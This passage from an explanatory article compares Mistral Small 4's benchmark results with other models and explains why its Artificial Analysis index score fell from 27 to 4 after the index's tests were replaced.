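Without reasoning, Small 4 scored four points higher than the earlier Small 3.2, so customers in April got better answers at a similar speed. With reasoning on, it also scored higher than Large 3, an earlier model with more than five times as many parameters.

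Small 4 ranked below other companies' models of the same size, and the firm called its balance of size and score less favourable than theirs. In the later list of medium-sized models, GPT-OSS was faster than Small 4, at 185 tokens per second to 160, and scored higher, with 24 points to 20 on the version of the index then in use. However, Small 4 accepts images, which GPT-OSS doesn't, and it did better on a test that penalises made-up facts, with −30 points to −50 on a scale from −100 to 100.

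The detailed results also make Mistral's score of 0.72 on the long-document test AA LCR look doubtful. Artificial Analysis measured a much lower 44.7%. According to Dataconomy, that score also comes from the reasoning mode (the model scored 21.3% without reasoning), so a difference in mode can't explain the gap. Mistral may have used other prompts or a more lenient grader. Artificial Analysis wrote the test and runs it the same way for every model, so its figure is safer for comparisons.

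Small 4's score on the index has fallen from 27 to 4 because the tests changed, not because the model got worse. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists several changes to the tests between June and November 2026, and none of the ten tests behind the score of 27 is still in the index in its original form.

The firm dropped tests that the best models had nearly mastered, often the ones on which weaker models could still score points. The version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June gave 6% of the weight to GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 6% to AA LCR and 8% to SciCode (scientific programming). Small 4 had scored 76.9%, 44.7% and 38% on them. These scores contributed 0.06 × 76.9 + 0.06 × 44.7 + 0.08 × 38 ≈ 10 points, about half of its total of 20 on that version.

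The new index replaces all three with longer, harder tasks, such as changing the code of real open-source projects or working through several weeks of a simulated business project with thousands of files. In the coding tasks, failing one essential check reduces the score for the task to zero. The two indexes measure different abilities, so the old score of 27 cannot be converted into the new score of 4.

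Directly comparing scores from the old and current versions of the Artificial Analysis index would be misleading. Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, scores 26 on the current version, and Small 4 scored 27 on the old one in March, but this does not mean Small 4 was the better model.

Scores are comparable only within one version, and the current version gives low-scoring models nearly the same score. Mistral's dense Medium 3.5 led Small 4 by 30 points to 20 in the summer and now leads it by 5 to 4. Small 4 has also fallen relative to other models of its size. In April it scored 27 against a median of 15, and it is now slightly below the median, which also rounds to 4. This decline is partly due to the harder tests and partly due to the stronger models that other companies have released since March.
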